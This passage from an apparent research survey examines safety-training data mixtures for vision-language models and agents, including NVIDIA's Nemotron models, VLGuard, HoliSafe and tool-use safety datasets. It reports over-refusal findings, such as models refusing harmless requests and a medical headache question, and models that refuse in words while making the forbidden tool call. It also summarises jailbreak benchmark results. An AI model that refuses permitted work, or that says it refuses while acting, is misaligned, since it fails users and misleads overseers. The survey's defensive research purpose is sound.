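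Abstaining resembles refusing, but the reason is different. The torn receipt involves no harm, and a model could learn to admit that it can't read something without getting better at recognizing dangerous requests. Abstaining can still prevent some accidents, such as when someone photographs a blurred medicine label and asks for the dose.

### Removing harmful items from the task data

NVIDIA also uses guard models and other scans to clean its task data, but this filtering does not train the model to respond to harmful requests, as safety examples do.

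For Nemotron Nano V2 VL, NVIDIA fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on its own Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2 and used the resulting guard model to exclude potentially illegal or harmful content. It also scanned its image datasets for known child sexual abuse material, though such a scan may miss images that authorities haven't already identified.

According to its public summary of training content for the European Union, NVIDIA also used automated screening to find explicit pictures and profane or inappropriate text in data from the web, and removed the flagged samples. The summary lists safety-alignment datasets among the company's measures for removing illegal content, although these datasets add refusals and don't remove anything.

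NVIDIA used two safety judge models to filter the data for the later Omni model, after general cleaning. The model card, *nemotron-3-nano-omni-30b-a3b-reasoning* (NVIDIA, 2026), lists the kinds of content they screened for, including references to weapons, criminal planning, harassment, profanity, violence and suicide.

The card doesn't specify whether one judge could remove a sample or both had to agree, which could greatly affect how many harmful samples remain. If each judge misses 10% of harmful samples and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the harmful samples remain when either judge can remove a sample, compared with 19% when both must agree. Letting either judge remove a sample would also remove more harmless samples by mistake.

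Some of the listed categories are broad enough to cause that problem. A museum label about a medieval sword refers to a weapon, and a poster for a suicide prevention line mentions suicide. If the filter removes most such items, the model may see these subjects mainly in its safety examples. It could then learn to associate them with refusal, unless those examples include plenty of helpful answers. NVIDIA doesn't report how many samples the judges removed or what share they removed by mistake, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

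Filtering and safety examples also depend on similar sources. NVIDIA trained the guard model for Nemotron Nano V2 VL on the Content Safety dataset, and later used prompts from that dataset in the safety data for Nemotron 3 Super. A type of harm missing from the dataset could therefore go undetected by the filter and also be absent from the safety examples.

### Many safety tests, few published scores

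The safety tests NVIDIA lists for the Omni model include VLGuard and RTVLM, which test responses to inputs with images, and Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks. NVIDIA also used its own tests for child safety and dehumanizing content, and tested for over-refusal. It ran safety evaluations with the model's reasoning switched on and off.

The card gives no scores for these tests, but it does give a passing mark for one of them, AEGIS, which covers 13 categories of harmful content. The model needs an overall score of at least 95%, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. People also review every response about suicide and self-harm. If the overall score is the share of safe answers, a model could pass with 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts.

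The card refers to both AEGIS 1.0 and AEGIS v2. AEGIS v2 appears to be another name for the Content Safety dataset, since NVIDIA's link to that dataset leads to "Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-Dataset-2.0." The safety data from Nemotron 3 Super includes prompts from this dataset. Even if NVIDIA tested the model on separate prompts, they were probably similar to ones it had trained on.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports one safety score in its main results. The score comes from VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants, which includes a spoken version of AdvBench's harmful instructions. The Omni model scored 100, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni scored 97.2. This is a good result for plainly harmful spoken requests. The model evidently didn't achieve it by refusing every request, because it also scored 95.0 on VoiceBench's ordinary questions from AlpacaEval. The test doesn't measure how the model responds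 to harmful images.

NVIDIA also mentions safety ablation studies, which remove or change one part of the training to measure its effect. These could show whether 9,000 image examples made any difference in a stage of 30.5 million samples, but the card doesn't include the results. So outside researchers have to rely on controlled tests of other models to estimate how much safety data a mixture needs.

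There is even less evidence for Nemotron Nano V2 VL. The benchmark scores on its card cover reading, reasoning and video, and none of them test how the model handles harmful requests. The closest result is from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The model's lowest accuracy was 0.75, on questions about age.

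In the same card, NVIDIA warns that the model is more susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection because the company optimized it for following instructions. NVIDIA evidently didn't expect 104,398 safety examples to be enough on their own, since it also recommends additional safeguards. It warns that without them, an attack on a model that controls other software could lead to someone running harmful code.

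### What NVIDIA leaves out

| Question | Nemotron Nano V2 VL | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|
| How many safety examples are there? | Counts by type of input | Counts for two of seven supervised stages |
| How often did training use each one? | Not given | Totals include repeats, but no repeat rate for safety data |
| How many are refusals, and how many are helpful answers? | Not given | Not given |
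| Where do the image safety examples come from? | Described only as public datasets | Not named in the data tables |
| How much did filters remove? | Not given | Not given |
| What were the scores on harmful requests with images? | Not given | Tests named, scores not given |

These gaps make the mixtures hard to copy. A developer could match the 0.26% share with refusals alone or with an even mix of refusals and benign contrast examples, and the two choices would probably produce quite different models.

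The Omni card and the technical report give different data totals. The card lists about 355 million samples and 717 billion tokens, while the report gives 434 million samples and 467 billion tokens. Repeated samples could explain the report's higher sample count, but not its lower token count. Dividing one document's safety count by the other's total would give an unreliable safety share.

The supervised data tables for the Omni model have no separate row for function calling, but the card does list large synthetic datasets for operating computers from screenshots. Three of them, GroundCUA, ScaleCUA and AgentNet, contain about 4.6 million samples in total, roughly 500 for each of the 9,000 image safety examples listed in Stage 4. The model scored 47.4 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 11.1 for its predecessor. None of the listed safety data is specifically about when to refuse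 an action on a screen.

### Nemotron 3.5 Super VL

NVIDIA released this larger model on October 15, 2026. It has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a single model for reasoning, tool use and visual tasks, so that companies don't need to run a separate VLM.

*Open From Data Center to Desktop*, NVIDIA's release announcement, reports roughly 3.8 million post-training samples, plus reinforcement learning in dozens of environments. It does not specify how much safety data NVIDIA mixed into the first round of fine-tuning. The total is about a tenth of the sample count for Nemotron Nano V2 VL, so a safety set of the same size would make up a much larger share. The 45,000 safety examples in Stage 5 of the Omni model, for instance, would be 1.2% of 3.8 million.

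Many companies are already training the model further. NVIDIA names users who have adapted it for credit analysis, dermatology and company takeovers, and two firms that trained it to resist cyberattacks. These companies add their own data after NVIDIA's, so NVIDIA's original proportions no longer describe the full training mixture. The open datasets in the announcement cover tool use, finance, instruction following, long inputs, fairness and visual understanding, so a company that wants to add refusals for harmful images may have to find them elsewhere.

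## How much safety data does a mixture need?

VLGuard's training set nearly eliminated harmful answers from LLaVA-v1.5 on two image tests, both when it made up 0.3% of the training data and when it made up 29%. The share of safety data is therefore not enough to judge a mixture by. The result also depends on what the safety examples contain, how often the model sees them and what it trains on afterward.

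### VLGuard's two procedures

Zong and colleagues tried both post-hoc and mixed fine-tuning. In the post-hoc round, they added 5,000 ordinary examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. This round took less than an hour on two A100 processors for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. In the mixed runs, which repeated the model's main fine-tuning stage, VLGuard made up 0.3% of the data for LLaVA and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2.

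In the table below, the first two columns of results come from VLGuard's own test set. ScienceQA contains school science questions, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their photographs. The 7B model's post-hoc results are for its LoRA version.

| Model and training | Harmful requests about safe images, ASR | Harmful images, ASR | FigStep, ASR | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
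| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, original | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 67.7% | 55.2% |
| Post-hoc | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 57.8% |
| Mixed | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, original | 80.7% | 55.9% | 92.9% | 71.6% | 57.5% |
| Post-hoc | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 57.6% |
| Mixed | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 59.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 88.2% | 87.3% | 93.6% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Post-hoc | 5.2% | 12.4% | 2.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |
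| Mixed | 6.3% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 54.2% |

The two procedures worked about equally well, and the VQA scores changed by less than three points, mostly upward. The safety data probably contributed little to the higher scores. Mixed fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average on the two VQA tests by 1.2 points. The average also rose by 0.8 points when the team removed harmful examples from the ordinary data and retrained the model on it without VLGuard.

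Three people also compared answers from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. For the 7B model after post-hoc training, they preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 93% of the time on harmful requests about safe images and 97% on harmful images. On harmless inputs they preferred its answers 55% of the time, so they saw no clear loss of quality. The comparison used only 30 examples of each kind.

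LLaVA answered 80.8% of the harmless XSTest questions when its post-hoc training included ordinary examples, but only 41.6% when it didn't. For this purpose, 5,000 text-only examples from the Alpaca dataset worked as well as examples from LLaVA's own data.

Zong and colleagues also kept the 5,000 ordinary examples fixed and varied the safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples, or 2% to 29% of the mixture. A small number of safety samples was enough for plainly harmful requests. Larger numbers helped mainly on AdvBench with the forced opening. The harmful requests in this comparison were all typed, so the results don't show how many examples a model needs to recognize harmful images.

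### HoliSafe's test of proportions

HoliSafe instead kept its 10,215 safety examples fixed and varied the ordinary data. It fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with the added image classifier, on four mixtures. The refusal rate here is the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Ordinary examples | Safety share | Average ASR | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
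| 10,000 | 51% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 41% | 19.2% | 0.1% |

The team chose 10,000 ordinary examples as the best balance between the two rates. The results don't strongly support that choice. Adding the 10,000 examples prevented 7 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless requests but led to 50 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. A developer who cares more about attacks could reasonably use less ordinary data. But the refusal rate was low even without any ordinary data, probably because about 22% of HoliSafe's own training examples have helpful answers. A harder test of over-refusal might favor a different mixture.

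This experiment shows the effect of dilution. The team's standard recipe makes five passes over the data, so the model would have seen safety examples about 51,000 times in every run, but the attack success rate almost doubled as the amount of ordinary data increased.

The model kept its general ability with the half-and-half mixture. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 52.3 to 52.4, and the changes in average for five other models the team trained ranged from a 1.2-point drop to a 0.3-point gain.

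The safety scores are harder to interpret because the wording of HoliSafe's requests often gives away the right label. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,400 HoliSafe cases in which the image and text are each supposed to be harmless alone. Seven separated safe from unsafe combinations better when they saw only the request. A lower attack success rate on HoliSafe may therefore come partly from learning its wording rather than understanding the images.

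### Does safety data need to contain harmful requests?

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what makes VLGuard expensive to build is unnecessary. They first changed one part of the dataset at a time: they removed the harmless questions, swapped the pictures for random harmless ones, or replaced every explained refusal with the same short sentence. After each change, they repeated the post-hoc training with 5,000 ordinary examples.

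They then replaced VLGuard with 2,000 harmless questions about medical images from the LLaVA-Med dataset, changing every answer to "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request." An invented example is an X-ray of a wrist with the question "Which bone is this?" and that refusal as the answer. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples that kept their normal answers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

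| Added refusal data | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered | XSTest unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.4% | 100% | 92.0% | 75.5% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| VLGuard without harmless questions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| VLGuard with unrelated pictures | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| VLGuard with one short refusal | 0.1% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
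| Refused medical questions | 5.6% | 0.2% | 90.4% | 82.0% |

The medical refusals contain no harmful requests, yet they stopped almost all the attacks. Three other models had similar results, with attack success rates of at most 3.6% on both image tests.

Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They argue that image training had given it a "compliance bias," a tendency to answer any request with an image, because almost every training example with an image has a full answer. In their view, a modest number of refusals corrects this bias, and the model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests determines which ones it refuses.

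Refusals made up 28.6% of the post-hoc data. If LLaVA had only learned to refuse that often, regardless of the request, it would still have answered about 70% of the attacks. Instead, it answered 5.6% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench and refused 0.1% of 1,000 questions from its ordinary training data. The team also trained LLaVA on only the opening words of the refusal and left it free to continue. It often went on to give a fitting reason that it had never seen in the new data.

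This agrees with the earlier finding that correcting LLaVA's hidden states can restore refusals without training. *DataRx* (2026), a study of text models, similarly suggests that small safety sets work because post-training mostly shapes behavior and doesn't have to reteach the underlying knowledge.

#### The case for harmful examples

Wang, Guan and colleagues give the best reply in the same paper, where they also added refused medical questions to LLaVA's full fine-tuning data, in amounts equal to 2% and 5% of that data. FigStep's ASR stayed above 99% in both runs, and MM-SafetyBench's fell only to about 60%. In mixed fine-tuning, VLGuard cut FigStep's ASR to zero while making up only 0.3% of the data.

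The 2% run had about 13,000 refusals, more than six times the number of samples in VLGuard, so the content of the refusals must matter, at least when refusals are rare. A likely explanation is that a long training run gives the model time to learn a narrow rule, such as refusing questions about medical scans. This rule fits the training data perfectly but does not help against FigStep, whose images contain written instructions. VLGuard's refusals cover several kinds of image, so a rule about harm fits them better than a rule about one kind of image.

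The short run also seems to have taught the model a narrow rule for when to refuse. After training on the medical refusals, LLaVA-v1.5-7B refused 11.6% of ordinary requests from another dataset, MMInstruct, compared with 1.0% after training on VLGuard. The team suspects this happened because many of the refused medical questions had asked for a description of the image.

Training the model to refuse questions from its own task data was worse. The supplement to *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* reports an experiment that drew the refused questions from LLaVA's ordinary training set and varied their number.

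| Refusals added to 5,000 ordinary examples | Share of mixture | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.4% | 100% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 2% | 78.0% | 92.8% | 69.2% |
| 200 | 4% | 58.3% | 73.2% | 69.3% |
| 500 | 9% | 48.5% | 30.2% | 68.2% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 29.8% | 3.6% | 66.2% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 16.9% | 1.0% | 55.2% |

The training mixture contained both refusals and full answers to the same kinds of questions, so the model had no consistent rule to learn. When the mixture included enough refusals to stop FigStep attacks, the model's ScienceQA score fell by up to 15 points.

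The tests also favor the medical refusals, since neither MM-SafetyBench nor FigStep penalizes a model for refusing too much. On MM-SafetyBench, the original LLaVA had an ASR of 96.4% when measured by phrase matching but 33.9% when measured by the guard model Llama Guard 3, largely because Llama Guard 3 classified many answers about health, finance and government as safe. In one published example, the fine-tuned 13B model refuses to suggest a cause for a persistent headache and fever, which counts as a success even though many users would call it unhelpful.

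In both tests, the harmful content also appears as text in the image, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model needs training pictures to recognize visual danger. Even so, using unrelated pictures sometimes weakened safety. For LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 language model, replacing VLGuard's pictures with unrelated ones raised the ASR on FigStep from zero to 38.4%.

Wu and colleagues report that training on ContraSafe-VL's contrasting pictures improved three kinds of VLM at recognizing risks that depend on the image and at balancing safety against over-refusal. Training on refused medical questions is unlikely to have the same effect, because nothing in them links the refusal to what the picture shows.

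Wang, Guan and colleagues are probably right that VLGuard mostly restored LLaVA's willingness to refuse and taught it little about harm. A low attack success rate therefore may not show that a model has learned to recognize harm. Their result isn't a good reason to train on refusals of harmless questions, since VLGuard needs no more examples than such refusals do and interferes less with ordinary requests.

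### Why 29% and 0.3% can both work

The two VLGuard procedures use the same safety data in very different training runs. Suppose a mixture has $n$ safety samples and $m$ ordinary ones, and training makes $E$ passes over it in batches of $B$. The number of updates and the number of times the model sees a safety sample are

$$\text{updates} = \frac{E(n+m)}{B}, \qquad \text{safety samples seen} = En$$

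VLGuard counts as 2,000 samples here because the two questions about each harmless image form a single conversation. Wang, Guan and colleagues count 664,801 usable samples in LLaVA's ordinary data. Both procedures use batches of 128.

| | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety samples | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary samples | 5,000 | 664,801 |
| Safety share | 28.6% | 0.3% |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
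| Updates | 164 | 5,209 |
| Safety samples seen | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety samples per update, on average | 37 | 0.4 |
| Learning rate (full fine-tuning) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

The shares differ by a factor of 95, but the number of safety samples seen differs only by a factor of three. The learning rate is twice as high in mixed training, so each update can change the model more.

Post-hoc and mixed training also start from different models. Post-hoc training has only 164 updates to change a finished VLM that already answers most harmful requests that include images. Mixed training starts from Vicuna, a language model that still refuses most harmful text requests. The safety samples have to preserve these refusals and extend them to requests with images while the model learns its visual tasks, which may be easier than restoring the refusals later.

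The order of the data also matters. In post-hoc training, the safety data comes last, so no later task training can undo its effect. In mixed training, about two-thirds of the updates contain no safety samples, but the samples are spread over the whole run. If all 2,000 safety samples came first, they would fill only 16 updates, and more than 5,000 updates on ordinary tasks would follow. Later training on harmless image data can undo much of the effect of safety training, so a model trained in this order would probably be much less safe.

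With a high share of safety data in a short round, such as 37 safety samples in a typical update, the model can also quickly learn to refuse too much, so the ordinary examples have to counteract this. With an average of 0.4 safety samples per update, this risk is smaller, and a more likely failure is that the model learns a rule too narrow to stop attacks.

NVIDIA's safety data shares of less than 1% should be compared with those used in mixed training, and by that standard they aren't alarmingly low. Nemotron Nano V2 VL has 34,187 safety examples with images, about 17 times VLGuard's 2,000. But LLaVA's results can't show whether that is enough for a model with far more task data and several later training stages.

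### When more data stops helping

Recent studies of other models also find that a few thousand safety examples or fewer can produce most of the gain. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a text-only Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety records. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 records to 1.00% with 1,000, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%.

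*SafeMol* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that works with molecules and text. About 2,000 added safety samples gave most of the improvement. They equal 0.14% of the base model's whole training corpus but 1.35% of its data on experimental procedures, the task most relevant to the risk. A quoted share therefore depends heavily on which total the developer divides by.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found little difference between using a quarter and half of its training set. The share of safe answers on SIUO was 75.8% with a quarter and 77.1% with half, and the attack success rate on FigStep was 8.8% with a quarter and 9.2% with half. The method looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that is linked to awareness of danger. Finding this direction may take less data than teaching the model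 what to answer.

The smallest set comes from Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. They trained the same model on 120 refusals (3.9% of the mixture), 1,400 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,548 examples of locating objects in pictures. On VLSU, a test of harmful requests about harmless images, the refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 92.9% when the request called for a text answer, and from 9.7% to 96.5% when the model had to mark a place in the image.

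Each part of this mixture was necessary. In one set of tests, the model trained without the 1,400 helpful answers refused every harmless request to point out a person. Removing all examples that required coordinates cut its success rate at locating objects from 65.5% to 6.7%. The helpful answers were the original model's own correct responses, so training on them reinforced what it already did well.

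The 120 refusals also had more opportunity to affect the model than their number suggests, because training ran for about 1,150 updates (three passes in batches of eight), seven times as many as in VLGuard's post-hoc round. In SPA-VL's size test, the 1,000 preference pairs that barely changed LLaVA gave only 125 updates.

#### Retesting VLGuard on current models

A recipe that suited LLaVA can be far too strong for a newer model. In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on VLGuard. These models can answer directly or reason first, so they counted a harmful request as handled safely only if both modes gave a safe answer.

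For Qwen3.5-4B, VLGuard raised this rate from 40.5% to 91.7% on USB-Hard, a difficult set of safety tests, but the share of harmless MOSSBench requests that neither mode refused fell from 86.5% to 3.7%. Across the three models tested, average scores on general image benchmarks fell by 5 to 11 points. The phrase "almost no cost" in the VLGuard paper's title was a fair description for LLaVA but clearly isn't for these models.

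The team's own mixture has 4,000 examples: 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 harmless ones that look risky, 700 visual math problems and 300 general instructions. After reinforcement learning on this mixture, Qwen3.5-4B scored 67.6% on the harmful requests and 81.6% on the harmless ones, and its general ability barely changed. The mixture prevented fewer harmful answers than VLGuard but left the model usable.

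The team also sampled eight of the model's answers to each harmful request and kept the request only if at least one answer was unsafe. Halfway through training, it repeated this selection with the partly trained model, so that the second half concentrated on requests the model still sometimes answered unsafely. The comparison with VLGuard changes both the data and the training method, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the mixture or the selection.

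## Does safety training carry over to tool calls and other actions?

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests in text often fail to refuse harmful tool calls and other actions. A model that declines to explain how to do something harmful may still do it if it has the right tool. Few studies have trained models on safety examples that involve actions, but in those studies the training sharply reduced harmful behavior.

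### What a function-calling example contains

A typical function-calling example, invented here, has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool description | `send_message(recipient, text)` sends a text message to a contact |
| Request | "Tell Priya I'll be ten minutes late." |
| Call | `send_message(recipient="Priya", text="I'll be ten minutes late.")` |
| Result | `{"status": "sent"}` |
| Final answer | "Done. Priya knows you're running late." |

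The model writes the call and the final answer. Outside software runs the call and returns the result.

A harmful request can use the same tool, such as "Tell Priya her job interview is canceled, so that I get the job." A safety example would keep the tool description but replace the call with a written refusal. Without such examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may make the model less likely to refuse. If nearly every training example with a tool description continues with a call, the model learns to start a call whenever it has a tool.

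*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that public function-calling data contains many examples of calling a tool and far fewer of holding back. To correct this imbalance, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests so that the available tool no longer fitted or a required detail was missing. For example, if a model has only a messaging tool and is asked "Is Priya free at six?", it should say that it can't see her calendar. If it is told "Send a message that I'm running late", it should ask who to send it to.

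They tested the new examples on an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA text model. After ordinary function-calling training, the model correctly made no call in 36.3% of cases where no tool was suitable. Adding the new examples to SFT raised this to 61.0%, but accuracy at making correct calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Preference training on pairs of right and wrong responses reached 78.1% on withholding calls and 62.5% on making them. So a model can learn to withhold calls without becoming worse at making them. These requests were harmless, though, so the test doesn't show whether the model would refuse a harmful request when a suitable tool is available.

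### Harmless agent training can make text models less safe

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained language models on harmless examples of operating websites or writing code to complete tasks. They then tested the models on harmful tasks of the same kinds, using text alone. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
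|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | Not tested | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

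After fine-tuning, every model completed more of the harmful tasks, even though GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often on the web tasks. Those two probably completed more because they had become better at using websites. Llama refused only 5 of the 63 harmful web tasks, down from 20 before fine-tuning. On the coding tasks, all five models refused less.

The original Llama began every refusal on the web tasks with "I cannot." After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to open with words that start a task, which fits the idea that agent data teaches a model to begin acting at once. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to open with "I can't," it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

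The remedy, called PING, searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds, and PING scores each one by how many harmful tasks the agent refuses and how many harmless ones it completes. The best opening raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 2 points. PING worked less well in some cases. Llama, for example, still refused only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks.

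PING does not change the models' weights, so the fine-tuned models must still have had some ability to recognize harm. This resembles the earlier LLaVA result, in which correcting hidden states restored refusals.

### Safety data made for tool use

Models that refuse most harmful typed requests can refuse far fewer harmful tasks that involve tools. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of the typed instructions in AdvBench, but only 18.2% and 9.1% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of tool-using agents. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) attributes this to a lack of safety training for agents. The two tests also contain different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

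In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six text models and found that each sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same response.

To build safety data for tools, Zhang and colleagues started with 240 short sequences of actions that could serve a harmful purpose. As an invented example, a sequence might be searching the web for an address and then sending an email. They then used a language model to turn each sequence into harmful requests, such as emailing a rival's employer a made-up complaint, and harmless ones, such as emailing a caterer about a late delivery. The harmless requests also included sensitive but legitimate work, such as security testing.

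Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones with simulated tools while the team recorded every call and result. The dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two existing function-calling datasets. NVIDIA also lists one of these two, Glaive, as a source for Nemotron Nano V2 VL.

The team fine-tuned three text models and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar but harmless ones. The task score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

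| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Simply telling the original models to refuse harmful requests worked much less well. It raised Qwen's refusal rate to 44.3% and Ministral's to 0.6%.

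The training needed both the harmless examples and the refusals. When the team left out the harmless examples, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, and it refused more of those tasks. Without the harmful requests, the model lost most of its safety gain. The higher scores for Qwen and Functionary probably come from practice with tools rather than from safety training.

The ToolSafety dataset has 15,569 text conversations with tool descriptions, calls and results, according to *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026). *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) uses images, but it trains the model to give safer answers, not to refuse harmful calls to real tools. Its 31,654 examples present the steps of a safety judgment as calls to imaginary tools, which makes the model's reasoning easier to check.

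### When the output is a location in an image

Robots and screen-operating agents often need a model to return a location rather than a sentence. In this task, called grounding, the model finds the place in an image that matches a description and usually returns the coordinates of a point or a box. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani and colleagues tested whether refusals carry over to grounding.

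Each harmful request appears twice, once as a question to answer in text and once as a request for a location in the image. In an invented example of the second kind, the model sees a photo of a crowded café with the question "Whose bag could I take without anyone noticing?" It can refuse, or it can return four numbers that define a box around a bag.

The test has 15,401 such pairs. Of these, 14,578 invite a stereotype, for instance by asking which person in a group uses drugs. Another 659 are harmful requests about harmless images from VLSU, and 164 ask a robot to cause injury or damage. Averaged over five vision-language models (VLMs), the refusal rates were:

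| Kind of request | Text answer | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Harmful requests about harmless images (VLSU) | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Robot safety (Asimov-2.0) | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less often when asked for a location. Misplaced boxes can't explain this, because the scoring counted a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal. If anything, this scoring made models that misplaced boxes look safer than they were.

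One of the models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it marked a target in more than 99% of cases.

#### Written refusals did not carry over

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the small mixture of refusals, helpful answers and grounding examples described earlier. They then removed the safety examples of one form or the other. In the table, "safety data" includes the refusals and the helpful answers that balance them.

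| Safety data in training | Stereotypes, location refused | Robot safety, text answer refused | Robot safety, location refused | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.0% | 45.7% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Text answers and locations | 92.8% | 79.9% | 68.9% | 24.7% |
| Text answers only | 0.0% | 63.4% | 3.0% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 91.7% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 55.0% |

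Training on safety data with text answers made the model more careful in text but slightly less careful with locations than before. The training mixture still contained the ordinary grounding examples, all of which ended in coordinates. The model may have learned from these to always give a location when asked for one, much as function-calling data can teach a model to always make a call.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the text-only version had 20 refusals and the location-only version had 100. But 20 were enough to improve refusals in text, so the smaller number probably doesn't fully explain the lack of transfer. Testing a version with 100 written refusals would give a firmer answer.

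Refusals in the location format carried over to text, but without helpful text answers to balance them, the model refused more than half of the harmless MOSSBench requests. Developers seem to need helpful examples in every output format, even if refusals in one format can affect another.

The training data had no robot requests, so the improvement on those requests is evidence of transfer. The transfer was uneven. The model trained on both forms refused to provide a location in 97.2% of cases where the target was a person, but in only 59.0% where it was the robot and 64.0% where it was property.

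#### Fine-tuning compared with safety prompts

A model might comply because a request for coordinates leaves no obvious room to refuse. The team therefore tried two safety prompts. A general one told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and the other also allowed it to return dummy coordinates as a refusal. They also trained a second version of the model to use such coordinates. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

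| Method | Harmful location requests refused, mean of three tests | Harmless requests refused, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt or fine-tuning | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| General safety prompt | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| Prompt allowing dummy coordinates | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning with written refusals | 86.1% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning with dummy coordinates | 93.5% | 7.1% |

Fine-tuning was far more effective than either prompt and led to fewer needless refusals on average. The average understates the increase on MOSSBench, where refusals rose by about 9 to 12 points, while refusals on each of the other four harmless tests changed by less than 5 points.

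The fine-tuned version with dummy coordinates was also trained on more refusals, so its higher score doesn't show that this format is better. The format does let software that requires a box still receive one, but the software would have to recognize the dummy box or it might click in the corner of the screen. The study scored only the model's output and never connected the model to a robot or a computer.

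### Training agents that operate screens

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained and tested an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, with only screenshots as input. Their dataset, SATraj-OS, contains 2,740 complete task attempts: 2,199 ordinary successes, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals.

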